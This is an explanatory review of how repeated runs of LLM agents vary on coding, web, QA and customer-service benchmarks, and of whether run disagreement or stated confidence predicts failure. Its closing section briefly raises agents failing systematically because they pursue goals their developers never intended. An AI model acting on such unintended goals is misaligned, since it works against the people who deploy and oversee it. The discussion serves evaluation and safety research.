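The overall score is fairly steady between runs because the many lucky successes and unlucky failures on individual tasks cancel out. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym has a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, it therefore solves 15.5% of the tasks every time, solves 37.4% (about 187 tasks) in some runs but not others, and never solves the remaining 47.1%.

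Bjarnason and colleagues also report a gap of 24.9 points, but they describe it in two ways. Their introduction calls it the gap between best-case and worst-case performance (pass@k and pass^k). Their results section calls it the largest improvement from pass@1 to pass@5, which Devstral-2 achieved in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The results section must be right, because DeepSWE-preview has a gap of 37.4 points between pass@5 and pass^5. Devstral-2's pass@5 in R2E-Gym was therefore about 60%, close to the 64% it scored with a single try in nano-agent. In R2E-Gym, the less suitable scaffold, it could apparently still solve most of the tasks it can solve in nano-agent, but much less reliably.

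### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

Web agents show the same pattern. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) compared a plain agent with three others that store memories or reusable skills as they go from task to task. They used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of a shop, a discussion forum and other sites. Each agent worked through the tasks three times with each of three models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B. On the shopping site, the plain agent with GPT-5.4-mini scored 37.4%, 39.0% and 39.0%. These scores differ by at most 1.6 percentage points, but the agent completed 35 of the 187 tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

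With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent beat a memory agent called ReasoningBank on the shopping site by 47.8% to 45.5% on average, but in the last of the three repetitions ReasoningBank led by 47.1% to 46.0%. Someone who saw only that repetition could have concluded that memory helps. Scores also vary more between runs when there are fewer tasks. On the forum, which has 106 tasks, the plain agent with GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.7%, 35.9% and 29.3% across the three repetitions.

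The published standard deviations show no sign that memory makes an agent's overall score vary more between repetitions. Pooled over the twelve combinations of model and website, the typical standard deviation was 2.0 points for the plain agent and 2.0 to 2.1 for the three others. Memory could increase the variation because a mistake on an early task can mislead the agent on later ones, which would make tasks within a repetition depend on each other.

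In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), Gupta, Bhatia and Li of Adobe studied a system that a company already uses to answer questions about its products. The system decides what to look up in the documentation, and how many searches to make, before it writes an answer. The researchers ran each of 739 test questions ten times and checked whether the system found the page known to contain the answer. It did so in 61.5% of runs. It found the page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten for 50.9%.

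| Agent and test | Runs per task | Average success | At least one success | Success every time | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, coding | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, coding | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |
| Plain agent with GPT-5.4-mini, shopping | 3 | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% | 18.7% |
| Plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash, shopping | 3 | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.3% | 11.8% |
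| Company documentation system | 10 | 61.5% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 18.5% |

More runs give a task more chances to show a mixed result, so the last column does not rank the agents fairly. The documentation system is rather steady, with mixed results on under a fifth of questions even after ten runs. If questions vary independently, its overall score on all 739 questions would have a standard deviation below 0.9 points. A company could use such data to forecast how many of these questions the system will fail tomorrow, but it could not tell which ones from a single run of each question.

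Gupta and colleagues also traced where runs of the same question part ways. A language model judged whether each pair of answers was equivalent, and 8,092 of about 33,000 pairs were not. In 43.9% of those pairs, the runs first differed in how they searched. The most common difference was simply the number of searches that the system launched at the start, which accounted for 20.1%. In another 18% the two runs followed the same steps and differed only in the final text, and 185 of those pairs contradicted each other on a matter of fact. (The percentages depend on the similarity thresholds that the researchers chose.)

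### The intraclass correlation and its limits

Mustahsan and colleagues proposed a single number to summarise how steady an agent is. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that lies between tasks (σ_b²) and not within them (σ_w²):

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

An ICC of 1 means that some tasks succeed in every run and the rest fail in every run. An ICC of 0 means that every task has the same success probability, so all the variation is between runs.

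The experiments tested models available in October 2025 on GAIA's three difficulty levels and on 50 questions from FRAMES. Another model, o4-mini, graded the answers, and runs longer than two minutes counted as failures. The table shows the GAIA results for two models with web search. The within-task variances are calculated from the published ICCs and between-task variances.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-task variance |
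|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's results on a given Level 3 question vary more from run to run than GPT-4o's, with about twice the within-task variance. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent, because its ICC is twice as high. Its ICC is higher because its between-task variance exceeds GPT-4o's by an even larger factor. GPT-4o failed almost every Level 3 question, which left little variance of either kind, while GPT-5 could solve some of the questions and not others.

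On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search was more accurate than GPT-4o with search (77.3% against 63.5%) but had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). GPT-5's variance within questions was higher (0.09 against 0.06), but its ICC was lower mostly because the variance between questions was half as large.

The ICC is useful for planning an evaluation because it determines how much information repeated runs add. It is a poor measure of an agent's dependability because it also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every question has an ICC of 0. Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. Developers who followed that rule would reject this agent in favour of one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend publishing the within-task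 variance alongside the ICC, which avoids the problem.

Their ICC estimates are also too high when there are few runs. For GPT-5 on Level 3, the estimate was 0.69 with two runs per question and 0.63 with 64. The decline comes from their formula, though they attribute it to regression to the mean. They estimate σ_b² from the variance of the questions' average scores, and with T runs per question that variance includes σ_w²/T from chance. Subtracting σ_w²/T would remove most of the bias.

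### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton compared the widest range of model generations. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026). Each model made five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 validation tasks and at each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They used only one scaffold per benchmark, so the results may not hold for agents built differently.

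Outcome consistency, the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, was modest for all the models, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. *New Paper*, a summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of an earlier version with 14 models, gave a range of 30% to 75%. According to the published paper, readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, so that range may be out of date. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their use of tokens and computing varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

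With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores about 0.2 on average, not 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split 4–1 or 5–0. The score also depends on accuracy. An agent with 90% or 10% accuracy can't score below 0.64, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score almost anything. So a weak model can look consistent just because it nearly always fails.

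This may explain one of the more surprising results, that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Princeton's *Key Findings* attributes the pattern to large models having more ways to solve a task. That could be true, but small models would produce the same pattern if they failed tasks on every run. Rabanser and colleagues themselves suggest such uniform failure as the reason some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks. Comparing small and large models only on tasks where their success rates are similar would help separate the two explanations.

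The paper's main claim is that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while a combined reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The combined score averages consistency, robustness to changes such as rephrased instructions or failing tools, and how well the agent's stated confidence matched its results.

This average lags partly because some of its components had little room to rise. Most models already scored close to the maximum on τ-bench for handling failing tools and changed data formats. The evidence for a lag is stronger in components that did have room to rise, such as outcome consistency and discrimination on GAIA.

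Rabanser and colleagues also discuss how they could be wrong. If the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that consistency would stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, and they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work without supervision.

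Agents built on newer and stronger models should have steadier benchmark scores simply because scores can vary less between runs as accuracy approaches 100%. On 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation between runs is at most 2.2 points for an agent with 50% accuracy, 1.3 points at 90% and 1.0 at 95%. The swings that Bjarnason and colleagues measured in 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to an agent that solves nearly every task, but they become relevant again when evaluators move that agent to a harder benchmark.

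### Longer tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Kimi K2.5, on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. It collected 23,392 runs, with three runs per task in each of two scaffolds. In the simpler scaffold, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 59.8% on tasks of up to half an hour and 50.5% on tasks of up to two hours. It was 52.1% on the longest tasks.

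The kind of work mattered as much as its length. With partial credit, coding scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is a rough guide to an agent's workload. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a coding task of the same length may need 15 to 25. The researchers also stopped runs that exceeded a fixed number of steps or 120,000 input tokens. Such limits affect long tasks most, so they may account for part of the decline.

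Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with task length than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure, but their data don't support this as a general rule. If the risk were constant and independent, an agent that solves a share s of short tasks should solve s⁴ of tasks four times as long. Eight of their ten models did better than that on the long tasks (30 minutes to two hours), including DeepSeek V3, which solved 85% when the formula predicted 74%. Qwen3 30B did worse, solving 75.8% of the short tasks, which predicts 33% for the long ones, but only 22% of the long tasks.

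They also compared the variance of outcomes on longer and shorter tasks. It was about 2.5 times as large on the longer tasks for the four strongest models but smaller for the weakest, so they called growing variance a sign of capability. These ratios mostly restate the average scores, because the variance of a yes/no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Longer tasks make a strong agent less predictable because it no longer almost always succeeds, and a weak agent more predictable because it now almost always fails. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2% on the two longer ones, which multiplies p(1 − p) by 2.2, close to the reported ratio of 2.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, the same calculation gives 0.31, and the reported ratio is 0.26.

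Results from tool use fit the idea that small differences build up over a run. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared scores across random seeds on BFCL, a benchmark in which models must call the right functions. Scores were largely stable on single-turn tasks but differed by up to about 3% on multi-turn tasks.

### Retraining with another seed

All the repeats so far used the same trained model, but retraining it with a different seed could also change the scores. This is an old concern in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Henderson and colleagues had difficulty reproducing published baselines in 2018, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* cites them among those who showed that reinforcement learning methods are highly sensitive to the seed.

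Recent experiments with language-model agents have found smaller differences between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent for machine-learning work three times, and the three versions solved 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of the test tasks. *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents based on Qwen3-8B with three seeds each, and the standard deviations for its own method were below 1.6 points on three benchmarks. In both papers, the main training methods ranked in the same order for every seed.

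These differences are about as large as those Bjarnason and colleagues found without any retraining, so some or all of them could be noise between runs. Separating the effects of retraining from that noise requires evaluating each retrained model several times. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) used this design for agents that do machine-learning research, with three training seeds and three evaluation seeds for each resulting model. Its training method produced average gains of 4.4% for the smaller model and 4.0% for the larger.

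Retraining may sometimes change scores considerably. The three versions in *MLToolBench* all started from the same partly trained model and differed only in the final stage of training, so they may understate the effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which did not test agents, fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and tested it at temperature 0. The variation from retraining was roughly twice the sampling error, which is about ±3.4 points for its 1,000-item benchmark.

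*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tested the most recent models by having agents train small language models to improve them. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Across three training seeds, the standard deviation of a small model's score was usually between 1 and 3 points, but sometimes much larger. One small model scored 65.0% on coding before Codex trained it and averaged 63.9% afterward, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. With that much variation, three seeds are too few to show whether Codex made the model better or worse at coding.

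Two retrained models could also reach the same overall score by failing on different tasks, so the score can't show whether they behave alike. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) noted that researchers had hardly explored how training randomness affects behaviour such as bias. It measured how much models' cognitive biases changed when each model was fine-tuned with three different seeds. It traces these biases mainly to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, though fine-tuning can shift them. A developer who repeats only the fine-tuning keeps the same pretraining seed, so the repeats miss any variation that arises in pretraining.

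## Whether disagreement between runs predicts failure

If a question has one right answer and an agent's runs disagree about it, some of the runs must be wrong. Disagreement is therefore an obvious warning sign, and anyone who can rerun the agent can check for it without access to the model's internals. It can't reveal mistakes that the agent makes in every run, so it works less well when more of the agent's mistakes repeat. In experiments from 2026, disagreement usually identified failures better than chance but missed many of them. Asking the agent for its confidence often worked as well, with a fraction of the computation.

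### Answering only when runs agree

The simplest measure is the agreement score. The operator runs the agent k times on one question and finds the most common answer:

s = (number of runs that gave the most common answer) / k.

Selective prediction uses this score as a filter. The system gives the most common answer if s reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise withholds it, perhaps passing the question to a person. Suppose three runs are asked where a film's director was born and answer Lyon, Lyon and Paris. The score is 2/3, so the system answers Lyon if the threshold is 2/3 but withholds the answer if the threshold is 1, which requires all three runs to agree. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the method works, raises accuracy on the questions the system still answers.

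The accuracy gained by keeping only the questions on which all three runs agree depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If an agent is right 70% of the time on every question and its errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, all three runs are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and all three give the same wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.1³, or 0.003. When the runs agree, they are right 99% of the time. If the errors all fall on one wrong answer, the second probability rises to 0.3³, or 0.027, and accuracy drops to 93%. If an agent instead answers the same 70% of questions correctly on every run and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the others, its runs always agree and the filter leaves its accuracy at 70%.

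Three matching answers are weak evidence about any single question. An answer that the agent gives only 37% of the time will still appear in all three runs about one time in twenty. The score is better suited to sorting a large batch of questions than to judging a single one.

### Eight thousand runs on HotpotQA

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) is the most direct test of whether disagreement between runs predicts failure. It used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from two documents. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and the agent could search them, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) each answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all.

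Mehta measured disagreement both in the final answers and in the paths, the sequences of actions that led to them. On average, a model took between 2.3 and 4.2 different paths per question. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where it took at most two paths, and 41% to 65% where it took four or more. The best measure of disagreement for each model detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC between 0.62 (Claude) and 0.78 (Gemini). These AUROCs are slightly inflated because Mehta chose the best measure for each model after seeing the results.

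The table shows what happens when the system answers only if three runs agree. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of a model's errors that fall on questions the system leaves unanswered.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Coverage | Accuracy when three runs agree | Errors on withheld questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 59% |
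| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 38% |

The filter raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but it also withheld many correct answers. For Claude, the withheld 38% of questions contained 59% of the errors, yet a single run would have answered 71% of those questions correctly. Some of the disagreement may only be about wording. On HotpotQA's yes/no comparison questions, Llama was right in 80% of runs, but its most common answer accounted for only 62% of them, which can happen only if the measure counts differently worded right answers as different answers.

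With Gemini, the filter did little better than random selection, since the 35% of questions it withheld contained 38% of the errors. Gemini gave the same wrong answer three times on about 17% of questions, compared with 7% to 8% for the other models. But the number of paths predicted Gemini's failures better than any measure predicted the other models' failures, so Gemini must sometimes have taken several paths to the same wrong answer. An operator who compared only Gemini's answers would have missed this warning sign in its actions.

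The agreement score is also poorly calibrated. The average gap between the share of runs that agreed and the share of answers that were right ranged from 9 points for Llama to 17 for Gemini. Mehta also ran the same four models on 50 coding tasks, and they ranked in the same order of consistency. But most of those tasks had no recorded outcomes, so these runs can't show whether disagreement predicts failure in coding.

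### Disagreement or just difficulty

Hard questions produce both errors and disagreement, so disagreement might only be a sign that a question is hard. To test this, Mehta rated each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models and compared questions of similar difficulty. On the 132 easy questions, accuracy was still higher where paths were consistent, by 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, but for Claude it was 0.5 points lower. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of paths and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

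Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, since Claude was both consistent and right on 68% of questions, leaving little variation to explain. That can only be part of the reason, because GPT-5 was consistent and right on 62% and still showed a relationship between disagreement and failure. The control for difficulty may also be too strict. Each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty rating, so adjusting for difficulty removes some of the failures that disagreement is supposed to predict.

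The filter still raised accuracy by 6 points for someone using Claude, whatever the reason. But if disagreement only indicates that a task is difficult, a cheaper indicator, such as one run each from two other models, might work as well.

### Failures that repeat

Claude took no more than two paths in ten runs on 61% of the questions its majority answer got wrong. The share was 46% for GPT-5, 32% for Gemini and 25% for Llama. The two most accurate models had the highest shares, as one would expect if erratic mistakes are the first to disappear when a model improves. Four models are too few to establish the pattern, but if it holds, disagreement between runs would become less useful for predicting failure as agents improve.

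Adding runs doesn't help much. When Mehta raised the number of matching answers required from Claude from three to five, coverage fell from 62% to 55% and accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Taking the majority answer of three runs didn't help much either. It improved accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points, while earlier work on single-step reasoning had found gains of 5 to 17 points. Mehta suggests that an early wrong search misdirects the whole run, and that the agent tends to make the same wrong search each time, a kind of error statisticians call bias.

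Some apparent failures among consistent runs are grading mistakes. On the 36 hardest questions, a model took a consistent path in 61 cases, and the grader marked the answer wrong in 52 of them. An annotator judged that about 30% of those 52 answers were correct, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

Longer tasks show how much a comparison of outcomes can miss. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 published runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical work across 32 applications. Each of 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times. Results were mixed in 22.5% of the combinations of model and task, while the model succeeded every time in 12.5% and failed every time in 65.0%. It follows that about 85% of the failed runs belonged to tasks that the model never solved in three tries. An alarm triggered by mixed outcomes would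 have missed them all. (Comparing the wrong outcomes with one another might have caught some, since runs can fail in different ways.)

Mixed results were a little more common on two other recent benchmarks with three runs per task. The rate was 28.0% in *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests work on scientific software, and 30.6% in *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests aircraft emergency procedures.

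Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, looked at whether failed runs resemble one another. They tested five models on function-calling tasks and on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with one run at temperature 0 and three at 0.7. A separate language model judged whether pairs of runs had reached the same outcome. Across the customer-service tasks, it judged 95% of pairs of successful runs equivalent, but only 40% of pairs of failed runs. Agreement is informative because success usually requires one particular result, while there are many ways to fail. But it doesn't rule out failure, since the runs in that 40% of failed pairs had apparently reached the same wrong outcome.

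The 40% is less certain than the 95%. The judge did well when Bouchard and Chauhan checked it against the customer-service database, but that check could not cover pairs in which both runs failed.

With a weak agent, agreement between runs can be a sign of failure. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four runs on 31 of the 50 airline tasks, and its sequences of actions were about as similar on those tasks as on tasks with mixed results. One agreement measure, which compares the sets of tools used, had an AUROC of 0.22 on the airline tasks, so higher agreement went with failure. This happened because the agent repeated itself most often when its plan didn't work.

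Whether failures repeat also depends on the task. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), agents retried failed tasks under five schedules that differed in how often agents saw their earlier attempts. On HotpotQA, agents did not recover from 46 of 64 initial failures under any schedule. On AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, they failed to recover from only 9 of 58.

The newest models still fail in this way. *LEAF* (2026) had agents including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 control robots in tasks with a hidden physical catch, and told them after each attempt whether they had succeeded. In one task, a transparent lid had to come off first, and none of the agents removed it in 36 attempts. In others the problem was visible, such as a weighted card tipping off a shelf, but the agents made the same choice in roughly 90% of later attempts. New agents that were told the cause succeeded 75% to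 100% of the time. The agents that repeated their choices knew they had failed. Independent runs don't have that information, so they would presumably agree at least as often.

### Asking the agent

The main alternative to agreement is stated confidence, in which the agent reports how likely it is to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, says that stated confidence requires only about one run, compared with k runs for agreement.

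Two studies reached nearly opposite results on whether agreement between runs or an agent's confidence better predicts failure. Mehta compared agreement with stated confidence on 100 questions, with five runs each. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama, while stated confidence was close to chance for all three, at 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, on BrowseComp (questions that take long web searches to answer), its Chinese counterpart, and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85.

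For two of the models, Li and colleagues also calculated ten measures of agreement over eight runs. On the web-search benchmarks, the best of the ten scored 0.84 to 0.86, and stated confidence scored higher in every case, at 0.85 to 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, agreement scored higher than stated confidence for both models, with 0.78 against 0.76 for one and 0.82 against 0.74 for the other.

Differences in model generation don't explain why the two studies conflict. GPT-5 is not obviously weaker than Qwen3.5-27B, yet its stated confidence was nearly useless in one study, while Qwen's scored between 0.80 and 0.92 in the other. Older and smaller models can also assess themselves well on some tasks. GPT-4o-mini's self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.77 in Bouchard and Chauhan's function-calling tests.

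The way of asking is harder to rule out. Mehta asked for a rating from 0 to 100 in a separate call after each run, while Li and colleagues had the agent report a number with every tool call. But they also tried a separate call, with one model on two benchmarks, and confidence was again a weak signal early and a much stronger one at the end. So using a separate call doesn't by itself ruin the signal, though the exact wording might matter.

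The unit of analysis also differs. Stated confidence can vary between runs of the same question, so it can in principle tell a good run from a bad one, while an agreement score is the same for every run of a question. This gives stated confidence an advantage for judging single runs, as in Li and colleagues' main tests, but not for judging the majority answer, as in Mehta's. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check because it judged whole tasks, counting a task as a success if at least half of ten runs succeeded. Stated confidence still did better than Mehta's path count, with an average AUROC of 0.77 against 0.63 across three newer models and three benchmarks.

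Part of the trouble is that the path count treats two runs as completely different if one contains a single extra step. Ma, Zhang and colleagues built a better measure by merging all ten runs into one map of the situations the agent encountered. For each situation that at least two runs reached, they calculated how often pairs of runs took the same action next, then averaged over the map. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so only 20 of the 45 pairs agreed at the start. All ten later reached the same second countertop, took the same actions from then on and succeeded. A path count would register only the different beginnings. The new measure had an average AUROC of 0.81, slightly better than stated confidence.

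The type of task seems to matter most. In the same study, with the same three models and the same way of asking, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89 on household chores but only 0.63 to 0.67 on WebShop, a shopping simulation. Bouchard and Chauhan had five models judge whether their own runs had succeeded, and one measure based on these judgments scored 0.75 to 0.85 on function calling but 0.23 to 0.66 on airline customer service. Self-reported confidence also did poorly on customer service in *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), where it scored an average of 0.51 across three models and three kinds of business.

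A likely reason is that some tasks leave the agent with evidence of its own failure. A BrowseComp question lists several conditions for the answer, so an agent that has found nothing that meets them all can tell that its search failed. By contrast, a wrong answer on HotpotQA usually comes with a paragraph that seems to support it, and an airline agent that has misread the refund policy sees a completed refund. This would also explain why stated confidence lost its lead on Humanity's Last Exam, where a search often can't confirm the answer. Nobody has yet tested the idea directly by running the same models on both HotpotQA and BrowseComp and asking for confidence in the same words.

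Agreement between runs and self-assessment predict failure about equally well in customer service and function calling. Bouchard and Chauhan report a mean AUROC of 0.705 for agreement in actions and 0.691 for self-assessment. Each figure uses the best measure of its type for each model and dataset, chosen from four measures of agreement and two of self-assessment, so the small difference is weak evidence that agreement is the better predictor.

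Stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even when it ranks the runs well. In Li and colleagues' longer runs, the agents ended with an average confidence of 65% but were right 31% of the time.

### Warning before the run ends

Stopping a failing agent early saves money and limits damage. Li and colleagues therefore measured how well the agent's confidence and four signals based on token probabilities predicted the outcome at each stage of a run. None had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its next action was to find relevant information, but the result was similar when the researchers asked about eventual success instead.

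Their explanation is path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, then combined the two and found Francis L. Bartels. Its confidence during the first search was about an approach it later dropped. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable switch, and the average was 8.5 switches.

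Confidence became more informative after the last switch. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, the AUROC of confidence was 0.54 one step before the last switch and 0.82 five steps after it, with similar rises on easy and hard questions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because the later step is also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more information anyway. An operator also couldn't use this pattern live, because nobody can tell during a run whether a switch is the last one.

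Results from command-line work support the explanation better. Commands create and change files, so switching course is harder, and agents did it in only half the runs. Halfway through, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. An outside observer can also predict the outcome better than the agent at that point. A second model that watched GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches had an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end of the runs, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

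For web research, Li and colleagues recommend letting the run finish and starting again if the final confidence is low. With two models on all three benchmarks, restarting was more accurate than making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dipped, for the same number of steps.

Lee compared failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, using the 515 task-model combinations in Toolathlon that had both. Lee defined each task's canonical path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. Each run's score was the number of tools in both the run and that set, divided by the number in either. On this scale from 0 to 1, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones. The difference is real but small, and successful runs were closer to the canonical path in only 60% of the combinations.

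No difference was detectable in the first half of the run, and little was detectable three quarters of the way through. The first tool call did not predict the outcome. Mehta found much the same on HotpotQA, where agreement at the second step predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually. The next call was 23 percentage points more likely to be to a tool outside the canonical set if the previous call had been. *AeroCopilotBench* points to a similar kind of lapse. For most models, more than half of the steps missed in a failed run were steps the same model had carried out in another run of that task.

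Lee calls the drift a cause of failure, but the timing is also consistent with failure causing the drift. An agent may turn to unusual tools because it is already failing, for example after a tool returns an error. Lee acknowledges that something else in a run could cause both the drift and the failure, and that only an experiment could settle the question.

The proposed remedy is untested too. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that have strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the new runs would keep to the canonical path as closely as successful ones do. A plain restart is no different from any other run, and about 49% of all runs in these combinations succeeded, so the gain would probably be about half as large. It would be smaller still in practice, because an operator doesn't know in advance which tasks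 the agent can sometimes solve.

*TRACER* claims the opposite, that useful warnings come early. Its score combines the model's uncertainty about its words with signs of trouble in the conversation: the agent repeats itself, a tool's output doesn't match the request, or the customer's reply doesn't fit what the agent said. The score takes the worst of these signals at each step and rates the run mainly by its worst steps. For complete runs in airline, retail and telecom customer service, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, higher than any alternative Tayebati and colleagues tested. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the alarm went off within the first fifth of the run in 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed retail and telecom tasks.

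Those percentages count only failed runs, so an alarm that went off at the first step of every run would score 100%. The figures mean little without the false alarm rate, which the study doesn't give. A rough calculation suggests it could be very high. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in retail, the score for complete runs had an AUROC of 0.67. If scores follow bell curves of equal width in failed and successful runs, a threshold that catches 97% of failures at that AUROC also flags about 90% of successes. The alarm uses scores from single steps, so its false alarm rate may differ.

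The two findings about early warning may conflict less than they seem to. Customer-service agents change bookings and accounts, so their early mistakes can have lasting effects. The same is true of command-line work, where confidence was moderately informative halfway through. To learn whether the findings really conflict, researchers would need to compare failed and successful runs at the same early point.

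## What variance reveals about the kind of failure

Repeated runs may also show what kind of failure an agent is prone to. An agent that makes a different mistake each time seems accident-prone, while one that reaches the same wrong result every time has a systematic problem. The cause might be a false belief, a badly written instruction or, most worrying to safety researchers, a goal that its developers never intended. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors divide between the two patterns and concluded that the longer AI models work on something, the more their failures resemble accidents. The study quickly drew criticism, mostly over what its measure can show about advanced AI.

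### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose an agent should refund a customer $100, but the amount y that it pays varies from run to run. Its mean squared error is the average of (y − 100)², which always splits into two parts:

mean squared error = (average y − 100)² + average of (y − average y)² = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely individual runs scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance's share of the mean squared error, which is variance / (bias² + variance). The three agents below have the same mean squared error but very different error-incoherence.

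| Refund paid | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| $102 or $114, equally often | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| $90 or $110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Averaging many runs would fix the third agent completely and do nothing for the first.

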